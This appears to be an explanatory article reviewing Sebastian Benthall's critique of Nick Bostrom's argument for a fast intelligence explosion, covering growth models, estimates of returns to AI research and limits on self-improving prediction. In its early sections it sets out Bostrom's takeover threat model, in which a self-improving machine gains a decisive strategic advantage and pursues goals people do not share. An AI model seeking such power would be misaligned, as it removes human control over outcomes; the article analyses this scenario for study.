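# Sebastian Benthall's critique of Bostrom's recalcitrance argument

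## Bostrom's recalcitrance argument and Benthall's answer

An intelligence explosion is a rapidly accelerating rise in a system's intelligence caused by the system improving itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine that reached roughly human-level general intelligence would probably go far beyond it within a short time, partly because it would be easy to improve. He called a system's resistance to improvement its recalcitrance. Sebastian Benthall, then at the School of Information of the University of California, Berkeley, replied in a short paper, *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), that recalcitrance may rise as a system becomes more intelligent, and that an agent can do little to improve its predictions by changing only itself.

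### Bostrom's schema and the speed of takeoff

In a chapter called *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, Bostrom asks how long a machine of human-level intelligence would take to become radically superintelligent. He leaves aside how long people will need to build such a machine. He calls the transition to superintelligence the takeoff. It begins when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country in 2014, and ends when the machine's ability vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. During the takeoff, the machine may pass the crossover, after which most of the effort to improve it comes from the machine itself.

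Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The boundaries are loose (a chapter later he counts weeks as fast and "many years" as slow), and he is interested in how much people could do in the time available. In a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties, train experts and try one approach after another. In a moderate one, they could use existing institutions to deal with the problem but would not have time to build new ones. In a fast one, they could do little beyond simple actions planned in advance, which he compares to opening the suitcase that holds the nuclear codes.

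The speed of takeoff also affects who ends up in charge. Bostrom looked at six strategic technology races of the twentieth century, including those for the fission bomb and satellite launch, and estimated that the leader was one to sixty months ahead of its nearest follower. A project that completed its takeoff in days would almost certainly finish before its nearest rival had started. It might then hold what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

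To estimate the speed he proposes a schema:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort applied to improving the system, whether by the system itself, the project that runs it or the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is the inverse of the system's responsiveness to that effort, so it is higher when each unit of added intelligence requires more design work. Bostrom warns that the expression is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence, design effort and recalcitrance.

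Readers usually give that warning too little weight. Bostrom adds that anyone who knew how much effort was going into a system, and how fast it was improving, could calculate its recalcitrance. Read that way, the equation is true by definition. It fits a machine that explodes and a machine that stalls equally well, so any forecast has to come from separate claims about how effort and recalcitrance behave near human level. In *What is optimization power, formally?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader of the book reports checking every index entry for "optimization power" and finding only an "empty definition", one vague word explained by others. This is a little harsh, since "quality-weighted design effort" does tell the reader what sort of thing Bostrom has in mind, but he attaches no unit to it.

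### Why he expects recalcitrance to be low

Bostrom does not think intelligence is easy to raise in general. Better diet and schooling have already yielded most of their gains in rich countries. Drugs that sharpen thinking might get easier to improve for a while, since researchers have neglected them, but further gains would be harder to find after the easiest fixes. Organizations are very hard to improve. People put vast effort into making them work better, and humanity's total capacity grows by perhaps a couple of percent a year. His claim of low recalcitrance is specifically about machines that have just reached human level. Such a machine could improve in its algorithms, its content (what it knows, as opposed to how it thinks) or its hardware.

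Bostrom is least sure about algorithms. He suggests that if programmers missed one key insight for a long time while everything else fell into place, the final breakthrough might take a machine from below human level to far above it in one step. He also imagines a machine that combines a set of specialized problem-solvers with a general reasoner. Improving the general reasoner would add nothing to the machine's performance until it overtook the specialized solvers, after which every gain would show immediately. He borrows another point from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that people see a wide gap between a dull person and Einstein where a less human-centered scale would show almost none. Steady progress could therefore look like a sudden leap. Bostrom concludes only that the difficulty of improving the algorithms is hard to predict. Even if it proved very high, he says, the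 machine might still be easy to improve in other ways.

Bostrom illustrates the role of content with a remote descendant of TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted information from 500 million web pages. He imagines that this descendant reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a machine. It thinks faster and remembers better than an adult but knows much less, so on balance it is at about human level. Within a few weeks it masters the Library of Congress, which makes it at least weakly superintelligent even though nobody has improved its algorithms. Bostrom says this can happen only if the machine reached human level without earlier access to the material, or without having been able to digest it.

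The reasoning about hardware is simpler still. Twice the money buys twice as many computers, which can run twice as many copies of the program. A system that started on a personal computer could expand by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, though one that already filled a supercomputer would cost far more to scale. Bostrom thinks that buying more machines might easily increase computing power by several orders of magnitude, and that custom chips might add one or two more.

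Bostrom calls such an untouched reserve an overhang, meaning hardware, data or algorithms that already exist and a new system could exploit at once. He considers a hardware overhang likely and a content overhang, chiefly the internet, quite possible. He thinks an algorithm overhang, meaning improvements already designed but not yet installed, is less probable.

### The objection that the reserves would already be gone

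In 2014, members of an online group reading the book questioned the condition Bostrom had stated. They asked why a machine that reads very fast would not already have read most of the internet while it was still stupid and learning to read. The same doubt applies to hardware. If computers are cheap and can partly make up for poor software, a project will have bought many of them before its system gets anywhere near human level. The overhangs look huge only if one imagines the machine reaching human level with every easy source of improvement still untouched.

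One reader suggested that weaker systems might be unable to use the material at all, so that the whole internet becomes usable in a single jump. The same reader saw that this jump would then need its own explanation, which the overhang cannot provide. Another possible reply is that a human-level machine could earn or steal resources that a weaker one could not. That would matter a good deal to a small team with few resources, but much less to a government program already spending all it could. Large technologies also seldom depend on a single key insight that arrives late, and nobody in the discussion gave a reason why intelligence should be an exception.

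Events have mostly favored the objection about content. Language models learned to read by training on much of the public web, so they took in the text before they became competent readers. The objection about hardware is weaker than it looks, because a project that needed a huge number of computers to build its system still has them when the system is finished and can use them to run copies.

Overhangs have another limitation, which the reading group also noticed: each is a one-time gain. A machine can read the Library of Congress only once. Any later growth must come from another source, and Bostrom expects optimization power to rise too. He argues that a machine that shows spectacular promise will attract money and researchers, and that after the crossover its own growing ability will drive its further improvement. He therefore thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is possible even if recalcitrance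 stays constant or rises slightly. His conclusion at the end of the chapter is more guarded than its reputation suggests. He writes that a fast or moderate takeoff "looks more likely", but he does not exclude a slow one.

### Benthall's reconstruction

Benthall's paper has a 2015 copyright line from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, but he didn't post it on the preprint server arXiv until February 2017. He posted a revised version in March. When he announced the paper on LessWrong, he wrote that the argument was more than a year old and might be dated, and he asked readers how the debate had changed since Bostrom's book. The revised version has the word "cite" in two places where a reference should be.

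Benthall breaks Bostrom's argument into nine numbered propositions so that readers can check whether the conclusion follows and see which premise it mainly depends on. The table groups the propositions by their role in the argument.

| Role | Propositions, in brief | Benthall's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| From growth to world power | **1.** A system with enough intelligence relative to others will have a decisive strategic advantage and determine the fate of the world. **2.** An intelligence explosion makes that advantage likely. **8.** Exponential growth in intelligence is an explosion of this kind. | Accepts 1 and 8 provisionally; names 2 as part of his focus |
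| How intelligence grows | **3.** The rate of change equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. **4.** If a system works on its own intelligence, its optimization power rises with that intelligence, and growth accelerates rapidly if recalcitrance is low enough. **7.** Recalcitrance is likely to be lower for machines than for humans, because of the physical properties of computers. | Adopts 3 as his model; attacks the condition in 4 and, in effect, 7 |
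| What the machine wants | **5.** Any intelligent system will have, or develop, the goal of raising its own intelligence as a means to its other goals. **6.** A machine's goals are unlikely to match human values. | Does not dispute 5; leaves 6 aside |
| Benthall's own addition | **9.** Part of improving one's intelligence in a domain is improving one's predictions in that domain. | Proposes it as a conjecture |

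In this story, a machine that can modify itself tries to become more intelligent because that serves whatever goal its programmers gave it (5). Machines are easy to improve (7), so its growth accelerates (4) until it has a decisive advantage (2). It then determines the future (1) in pursuit of aims that people probably do not share (6).

Benthall says he will concentrate on Propositions 2 to 5, but he contests only the clause at the end of 4, that recalcitrance is low enough. He keeps the schema in 3. He says the motive in 5 is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient, because a machine that wants to improve must also be able to. Proposition 7 is supposed to establish the contested clause, but he does not list it among his targets or go through Bostrom's reasons for it one by one.

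Benthall's summary also departs from the original in two places. Proposition 5 speaks of "any intelligent system", whereas the passage he quotes from Bostrom in its support says that such goals are "likely to be pursued by a broad spectrum" of agents. This matters little, since Benthall does not dispute the premise. The change in Proposition 7 matters more. Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance near human level rests heavily on timing, because it relies on overhangs, reserves that lie unused until a machine can exploit them. Benthall replaces these with the physical properties of computers, and so omits the part of the argument most open to attack.

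### From intelligence to prediction

Benthall thinks "intelligence" is too vague a term for anyone to say how hard intelligence would be to increase, so he looks for narrower tasks. Bostrom lists abilities that would speed a takeoff, such as hacking, strategizing, technology research and amplifying intelligence itself. He also lists things that agents with almost any goal would find useful, including better cognition and better technology. Benthall notes that the two lists overlap considerably, and infers that an intelligence explosion requires only the skills that go into making a system more intelligent, not superiority in every field.

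Benthall picks prediction because it helps with nearly every goal and because statisticians have studied it closely. Hacking depends partly on predicting computer networks, and social manipulation partly on predicting people. Using Proposition 9, he concludes that there will be no autonomous intelligence explosion if getting smarter in any domain includes getting better at predicting it and if prediction is highly recalcitrant. The conjecture doesn't fully support this inference, because prediction might be one of several parts of intelligence, and a system that couldn't get better at it could still gain a great deal from the others.

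Benthall hopes that focusing on narrower tasks will let researchers base their judgments about recalcitrance on statistics and computer science. His paper offers a growth model, in which recalcitrance rises with intelligence and no explosion follows, and an informal analysis of Bayesian prediction (revising probabilities as data come in) in terms of accuracy, speed, prior and data. It proves no theorem of computational complexity, the field that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size.

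### How much he claims, and what he recommends

The paper's subtitle is *Refuting Bostrom's Superintelligence Argument*, and in the abstract Benthall writes that he considers the catastrophic outcome and rejects its possibility. The body of the paper is more careful. After presenting the growth model, he calls it "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, and he says much the same of the whole paper in his closing discussion. One of the first people to comment on the paper online fairly called the title hyperbole for this reason. Benthall's firmest statement about the odds is conditional. He says that researchers can dismiss the probability of an explosion as negligible if they can show that recalcitrance on the essential tasks is predictably high. He offers his study of prediction to show how such an analysis could go.

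Benthall's practical advice follows from his belief that algorithms are not the bottleneck. To predict better, a system would above all need faster hardware and better data. It would have to get both from its surroundings, where they may become harder to obtain over time. Benthall therefore expects many systems to compete for these resources, with no single system in control. He suggests that regulators of computing hardware and data storage may matter more than the people who design algorithms, and he wants people who worry about AI to turn their attention to who may collect and keep data.

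Commenters doubted that such regulation could work. Rules strict enough to keep anyone from assembling the computing power for a dangerous system would also catch companies that run online games or ordinary business servers, and no government could enforce them beyond its own borders. The advice also seems inconsistent with the paper's title, since a regulator would have little reason to ration computers and data if Benthall had refuted the danger. Bostrom expected a new machine to find hardware and data in plentiful supply, so much of the disagreement is about how hard it would be for a human-level machine to get more of them.

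## Growth when recalcitrance rises with intelligence

Benthall keeps Bostrom's equation and disagrees only about the values of its terms. If recalcitrance rises along with the machine's own effort, growth may speed up, hold steady or slow down, depending on which rises faster.

### Bostrom's two worked examples

Bostrom works through two cases in Box 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), on pages 75 to 77. In the first, the machine supplies all the effort, its optimization power equals its intelligence I, and recalcitrance is a constant k:

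dI/dt = I / k

The solution is exponential, so intelligence keeps doubling in equal periods. The equation doesn't fix the value of k, so a doubling could take seconds or decades.

The second case is far more explosive. Bostrom supposes that outside researchers supply a constant effort, h, and that the machine's capacity doubles every 18 months. This is roughly what Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and better software delivered in the past. Each doubling adds more units of capacity than the one before. If the same effort keeps buying larger gains, each unit must be getting cheaper, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. Then the machine adds its own effort to that of the researchers:

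dI/dt = (h + I) × I

Bostrom measures time from the crossover, where I equals h. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, and at 18 months the formula gives infinity, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Bostrom doesn't expect a real machine to reach it. He says the pattern would break down near the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. He offers both cases only as illustrations.

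David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the second case rests on a misreading of history, because effort was not constant. He cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the capacity of chips took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, and concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising.

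That doesn't follow, because the 18-fold increase is in effort per doubling, and Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity about three million times. The last doubling therefore added about three million times as many units as the first for 18 times the effort, so effort per unit fell enormously. Accounting for the 18-fold increase changes Bostrom's recalcitrance from 1/I to roughly 1/I^0.8, which still leads to a singularity, but a later one.

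Thorstad's better objection is that growth in transistor counts is not the same as growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance.

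### Benthall's curve

Benthall lets recalcitrance rise in a straight line with intelligence:

dI/dt = (a·I + b) / (c·I + d)

In the numerator, a·I is the machine's own effort and b is the effort of outsiders. In the denominator, recalcitrance starts at d and rises by c for each unit of intelligence. Once I is large, b and d hardly matter and the growth rate approaches a/c. Intelligence then grows linearly, and Benthall concludes that there would be no explosion.

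The growth rate approaches a/c from below, as Benthall says, only if a·d is greater than b·c. If a·d is less than b·c, the rate starts above a/c and falls toward it, and if the two are equal, the rate is constant. For example, suppose a, c and d are all 1 and a large outside team makes b equal to 10. The rate is then 5.5 when I is 1 and 1.9 when I is 9, and it keeps falling toward 1. The team makes fast progress at first, but the machine's growing contribution never makes up for the increasing difficulty of the problems. This error doesn't weaken Benthall's argument, because a falling growth rate is even further from an intelligence explosion.

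Benthall makes a more important mistake about the book when he writes that Bostrom never mentions that recalcitrance might increase with intelligence. On page 66 Bostrom says that people often make the easiest improvements first, "leading to diminishing returns (increasing recalcitrance)" as the low-hanging fruit runs out. Benthall uses the same image of fruit to explain why recalcitrance might rise. On page 69 Bostrom says that computer emulations of the brain may again become harder to improve after a period of easy gains. On page 73 he allows for "moderately increasing" recalcitrance even in a fast takeoff, and he makes a similar remark on page 74. Benthall's complaint is fair only as a comment on Box 4, where neither example has rising recalcitrance. Both men accept that recalcitrance can rise, so they need to argue about how steeply it does.

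### How steep the rise has to be

Suppose the machine's effort equals its intelligence, I, and recalcitrance equals I^s. Then dI/dt = I^(1 − s). The table gives the time a machine needs to go from an intelligence of 1 to 1,000, where one unit of time is how long the first doubling would take if intelligence kept growing at its starting rate.

| s | Recalcitrance when I rises tenfold | Growth | Time from 1 to 1,000 |
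|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Falls to a tenth | Reaches infinity in finite time | 1.0 |
| 0 | Stays the same | Exponential | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | Roughly triples | Accelerating, but slower than exponential | 61 |
| 1 | Rises tenfold | Linear | 999 |
| 2 | Rises a hundredfold | Decelerating, but without an upper limit | 500,000 |

One early reader of Benthall's paper objected online that high recalcitrance would not be enough for his argument. Recalcitrance would have to increase at least linearly with intelligence, in the range that matters, and Benthall had given little support for that. Whether the reader is right depends on what counts as an explosion. If an explosion requires growth that is at least exponential, any s above zero prevents one, and the reader's condition is stricter than necessary. But an explosion in the ordinary sense is a rapidly accelerating rise, and growth accelerates for every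 s below 1. When s is 0.1, the thousandfold rise takes about 10 units of time, compared with 6.9 in the exponential case. When s is 0.5, it takes nine times as long as in the exponential case. The reader is therefore close to right, because a gentle rise in recalcitrance does very little to support Benthall's argument, and "low-hanging fruit" doesn't indicate how steep the rise is.

The phrase "in the range that matters" is just as important. A simplified version of Benthall's curve, with no outside effort, is

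dI/dt = I / (1 + c·I)

Suppose a machine's intelligence, I, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of I/(1 + cI), where 1 + cI is recalcitrance and c sets how quickly it rises with intelligence. Growth is roughly exponential until I reaches about 1/c, and then becomes roughly linear. If c is 0.001, the change comes at around 1,000 times the starting level, and the machine goes from 1 to 1,000 in about 7.9 units of time. If c is 1, the change comes at the start, and the same climb takes about 1,006 units. Benthall shows that growth could become linear in this way, but he gives no reason to expect the change near human level rather than far above it.

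Linear growth can also be fast in real time. If the unit of time is an hour, 1,006 units is six weeks. If the unit is a year, even exponential growth takes seven years to raise intelligence a thousandfold. Whether governments would have time to react therefore depends on the unit of time as well as the shape of the curve.

The shape of the growth curve also depends on the unit used to measure intelligence. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), gives the example of chess programs. Their progress has been roughly linear in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A change of scale can therefore remove Benthall's contrast between linear and exponential growth. A singularity would remain under this change, because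 if a measure goes to infinity at a certain date, its logarithm does too.

Whatever scale is used, the outcome depends on how much research a machine can do at each level, and Thorstad's chess ratings bear on this. If a machine's ability to do research rises only as fast as its rating, while the computing power behind it grows exponentially, its research falls further and further behind what the next gain requires. But if its research rises in proportion to its computing power, perhaps because it can run twice as many useful copies on twice the computers, the linear ratings don't prevent an explosion.

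### What the returns to research look like

Economists avoid some of this trouble by measuring AI software by the research labor it can supply. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the equation

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After full automation, they assume, effort is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate then rises if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter r, the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

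Each recalcitrance curve corresponds to a value of r. If effort is proportional to intelligence and doubling effort doubles the rate of progress, r equals 1/(1 + s). Constant recalcitrance gives r = 1, and Benthall's linear case gives r = 0.5. Between those values, the machine gains more intelligence each year than the year before, but its percentage growth falls. Chan and colleagues say that progress fades whenever r is below 1, but absolute growth stops accelerating only when r is 0.5 or lower.

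Thorstad's case for diminishing returns is therefore also incomplete. He has good evidence that ideas get harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He adds that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, so having machines do the research would not remove it. But this establishes only that β is greater than zero, which the growth models already assume. To show that an explosion fails, he would need numerical estimates showing that β outweighs λ.

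Several groups have tried to produce estimates by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, used the number of people publishing in a field to approximate research effort. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision in 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate and collects the earlier ones.

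| Estimate | What it covers | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running models, against staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

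No central value is near Benthall's 0.5, though two of the ranges extend past it. Only one range is entirely above 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 for software in general. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says returns may be high enough for growth toward a singularity, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

Whether r is slightly below or slightly above 1 matters much less to Benthall's argument than whether it is near 0.5. With the same simplification as before, a machine with r = 0.83 needs about 15 units of time for a thousandfold rise, and one with r = 1.07 needs about 5.6. These times differ by less than a factor of three, even though the first machine's growth rate fades and the second is heading for a singularity. Benthall's linear machine needs 999 units.

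Tadepalli's estimate is the most relevant to a population of AI researchers because it relies mainly on the cost of running a finished model, whereas most earlier work used the cost of training. Tadepalli pools four measures of efficiency into growth of 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, then divides that by growth of 0.86 in research staff. The inputs are uncertain, since one of the four measures puts efficiency growth at only 0.09 a year, less than a tenth of the pooled figure.

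Tadepalli adds a second requirement, that AI must take over new research tasks quickly enough to keep the tasks left to people from holding up progress. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs, though Tadepalli declines to treat that figure as the probability of an explosion.

Chan and colleagues work out what the higher estimates would mean. They average Ho and Whitfill's results and assume that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at the start. Each later doubling then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast as today after roughly a year and a half. Their average puts λ at 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. This is an odd value, because growth models normally hold λ to 1 or less on the grounds that researchers get in each other's way. With the same r but λ set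 to 1, reaching the tenfold speed takes nearly two years.

The estimates of r may be too high or too low. Researchers made their software advances while computing power was growing rapidly, and some of those advances work well only at large scale, so some of the gains counted as software progress may have come from hardware. But most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which may make them too low. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will run into computational and physical limits. This is Benthall's bend, and nobody knows how far off it is.

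Even with a high r, a machine would not follow the curve in Box 4 all the way up. Ord points out that self-improvement happens in rounds, because a system has to build its successor before the successor can start work. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If generation time cannot fall below some minimum, no singularity is possible, however large the gain in each round. In Bostrom's second example, the step from 500 to 1,000 times the crossover level takes about 19 hours, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Faster methods may shorten training a great deal, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can shrink toward zero. He expects growth to speed up while the rounds get shorter, then perhaps become a very fast exponential before it levels off.

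This supports Benthall less than it might seem to. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress. He also warns that measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because that depends on how the whole curve behaves.

### Why fast progress doesn't reveal recalcitrance

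METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time had averaged 196 days, or about 6.4 months. The faster doubling could be a sign that AI is getting easier to improve.

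But the trend gives only the rate of change. Recalcitrance is effort divided by that rate, and effort has been rising fast. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, according to figures that Tadepalli uses. AI now does part of the work too. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Companies have also used much more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), a LessWrong post, forecast that the trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing budgets, but it had not slowed by November.

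A rough calculation shows that the same trend in time horizons fits very different values of r, depending on the inputs assumed. Suppose that the time horizon is a fair measure of capability. It now doubles 3.3 times a year, while a 2.3-fold rise in staff is about 1.2 doublings, so r would be about 2.7 if staff were the only input. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46 percent of the growth in horizons and computing power for the rest, which lowers r to about 1.2. If help from AI has also made total research effort grow twice as fast as staff, r falls to about 0.6, which is close to Benthall's linear case.

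METR's time horizon may not be a fair measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the recent speed-up to reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. It cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Ord adds that a system could reach an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. To get better estimates of r, Chan and colleagues want AI companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, computers for experiments and computers for running AI researchers.

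## How far an agent can improve its own predictions

A slowdown in the growth of a machine's intelligence prevents an intelligence explosion only if it happens near human level. Benthall looks to prediction for a reason it might happen there. He takes getting smarter to include predicting better, so he asks how far a machine could improve each of four factors in prediction by working only on itself.

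### The four factors

Benthall models the machine as a Bayesian agent, which updates the probability of each hypothesis with the formula

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability the agent gives to hypothesis H before it sees the data, D. P(D|H) is the probability of seeing those data if H is true, and P(D) is the total probability of seeing them across all hypotheses. The result, P(H|D), is the agent's new probability for H.

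Suppose an agent has to predict whether a pump will fail this week. Pumps of this kind fail in 1 percent of weeks. A vibration alarm sounds in 90 percent of the weeks that end in failure and in 5 percent of the others. If the alarm sounds, the probability of failure is

(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.154

or about 15 percent. The figure is still low because failures are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones by more than five to one.

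| Factor | In the pump example | What bounds it | Benthall's verdict on its recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Doing the sum correctly | A perfect update | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed | Doing the sum sooner | The hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | Starting from a better figure than 1 percent | The true prior | Infinite, because the agent can't alter it |
| Data | A second alarm, or a more reliable one | Nothing | Unknown |

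Infinite recalcitrance means that no amount of design effort produces further improvement. Benthall adds that more data don't always help, because correctly updating on a biased sample can make predictions less accurate. He grants that statisticians may dispute the formula as a model of prediction, but asks readers to set that objection aside for the sake of the intuition.

### A limit and the distance to it

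Accuracy has an upper limit, because no machine can improve on a correct answer. Readers on LessWrong objected that Benthall had shown only that this limit exists, when what matters is how far above human level it is. In their view, he infers, without justification, that self-improvement will never get far from the claim that it must stop somewhere, which hardly anyone disputes.

A small change to the growth model supports them. Suppose recalcitrance is 1/(1 − I/L), which stays close to 1 while intelligence, I, is small and goes to infinity as I approaches a ceiling, L. If the machine's effort equals its intelligence and the ceiling is at a million, the climb from 1 to 1,000 takes 6.9 units of time, the same as with no ceiling. If the ceiling is at 2,000, the climb still takes only 7.6 units, because the ceiling barely slows the machine until it gets close.

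An agent can improve the accuracy of its predictions a great deal before it reaches the limit. The pump had only one possible fault, but if n causes can each be present or absent, there are 2^n combinations, and an agent that works out P(D) directly has to add up a term for each one. Ten causes give 1,024 combinations, thirty give about a billion, and three hundred give more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

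An agent can often avoid most of this work by using a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others. But no known shortcut works for every network. As Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Cooper showed that a network can encode any puzzle about whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions, so a fast method for all networks would also solve all such puzzles fast. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even guaranteeing an answer within a set margin of the true probability is NP-hard. Random sampling doesn't remove this difficulty either, unless most complexity theorists are wrong about how hard these puzzles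 are.

These theorems lend Benthall some support, since they suggest that the last steps toward a perfect update would take a machine an enormous amount of computation. But they also mean that every real agent approximates, and some approximations are much better than others. In 1997 Dagum and Luby found a fast sampling method for networks without extreme probabilities. Their condition limits how much the probability of any one observation can vary with its causes. In the pump example, the alarm is 18 times as likely to sound before a failure as otherwise, a modest ratio. If it sounded only before failures, the ratio would be infinite and the method would no longer be guaranteed to be fast. Hard cases arise when some variables nearly determine others.

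*Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) describes a better algorithm that isn't meant to beat the worst case. The algorithm breaks up a network by reworking the parts that are hardest for a sampling method. The paper also makes the general point that worst-case hardness doesn't make research on faster inference worthless.

In practice, speed also falls short of its limit. Suppose that thirty yes-or-no variables form a chain, each depending only on the one before it. A program that lists every combination must go through about a billion cases. A program that works along the chain gets the same answer on the same computer with about 116 multiplications, which is millions of times less work. Few problems have such a simple structure, but Tadepalli's pooled estimate of software progress still implies that efficiency grows by a factor of about two and a half each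 year. Developers could hardly sustain that rate if their algorithms were near the limit of the hardware.

Benthall's formula also takes hypotheses as given, whereas a forecaster has to think of them. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, retells the case of Bill Flack, an amateur forecaster who had to estimate whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. The obvious hypothesis was that Israel had poisoned him. Flack also considered that Palestinian enemies might have done it, or that someone had contaminated the body after death, and each additional possibility made a positive test more likely. He read up on the science of polonium, but the additional hypotheses came from thinking about the question. Under Benthall's four factors, this has to count as a gain in accuracy, because a perfect update would have covered every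 hypothesis from the start.

### Handing down a better prior

Benthall's claim about the prior is true by definition. The prior contains whatever the agent believed before it learned anything, so anything it learns afterward counts as data. An agent that changed its prior without evidence would be guessing.

This barely restricts a real machine. After the first alarm, the agent's 15 percent becomes the starting point for its next update, and a second, independent alarm raises it to 77 percent. If the agent then builds a successor, it can set the successor's prior at 77 percent. Strictly speaking, this doesn't alter the original prior, but the successor starts out with what the agent had to learn, and it may also have a better design.

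A poor prior also matters less as data accumulate. Each alarm multiplies the odds of failure by 18, so one extra alarm more than corrects for a starting probability that was ten times too low. Only a prior of zero can't be corrected this way, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

Language models offer a rough parallel. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary model of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with a version specialized for programming. The programming model started 3.6 points behind in mathematics but finished 0.7 points ahead after both models had trained on coding puzzles that they generated themselves. People chose those two starting points, but a machine designing its successor could run the same comparison and keep the better model.

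### Data that a machine can make for itself

Benthall leaves the recalcitrance of data open because it depends on the agent's surroundings. He says an agent can't collect data "purely autonomously", since it has to interact with whatever it is trying to predict. In some domains, though, the thing it is trying to predict is another program on the same computer. For example, an agent can determine who won a game by applying the rules, find out what a piece of code outputs by running it, and confirm a formal proof with a proof checker.

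Zhao and colleagues built their system around this kind of feedback. A single model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then works out one of the three from the other two. It gets no reward for setting a puzzle it always or never solves, and the most for one it solves only occasionally. Programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The system used no outside problems during this training, but every model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

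Getting such a system to keep improving is harder. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that earlier methods level off because the model that writes the problems drifts toward convoluted ones, which earn it a reward but teach the solver nothing useful. They worked with 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. For each statement the solver had not yet proved, a second model wrote a simpler related problem, and a third scored that problem for relevance and clarity. All three started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Without the scorer, more than 80 percent of the invented problems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", a sign of the drift toward convoluted problems.

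After 200 rounds, the small model had solved more of the statements than a related model of 671 billion parameters could solve in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each statement and trained on its successes. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to its progress that levels off, though 7 percent higher than the one for ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers supplied the target statements and revised the scorer's instructions by hand after reading its output.

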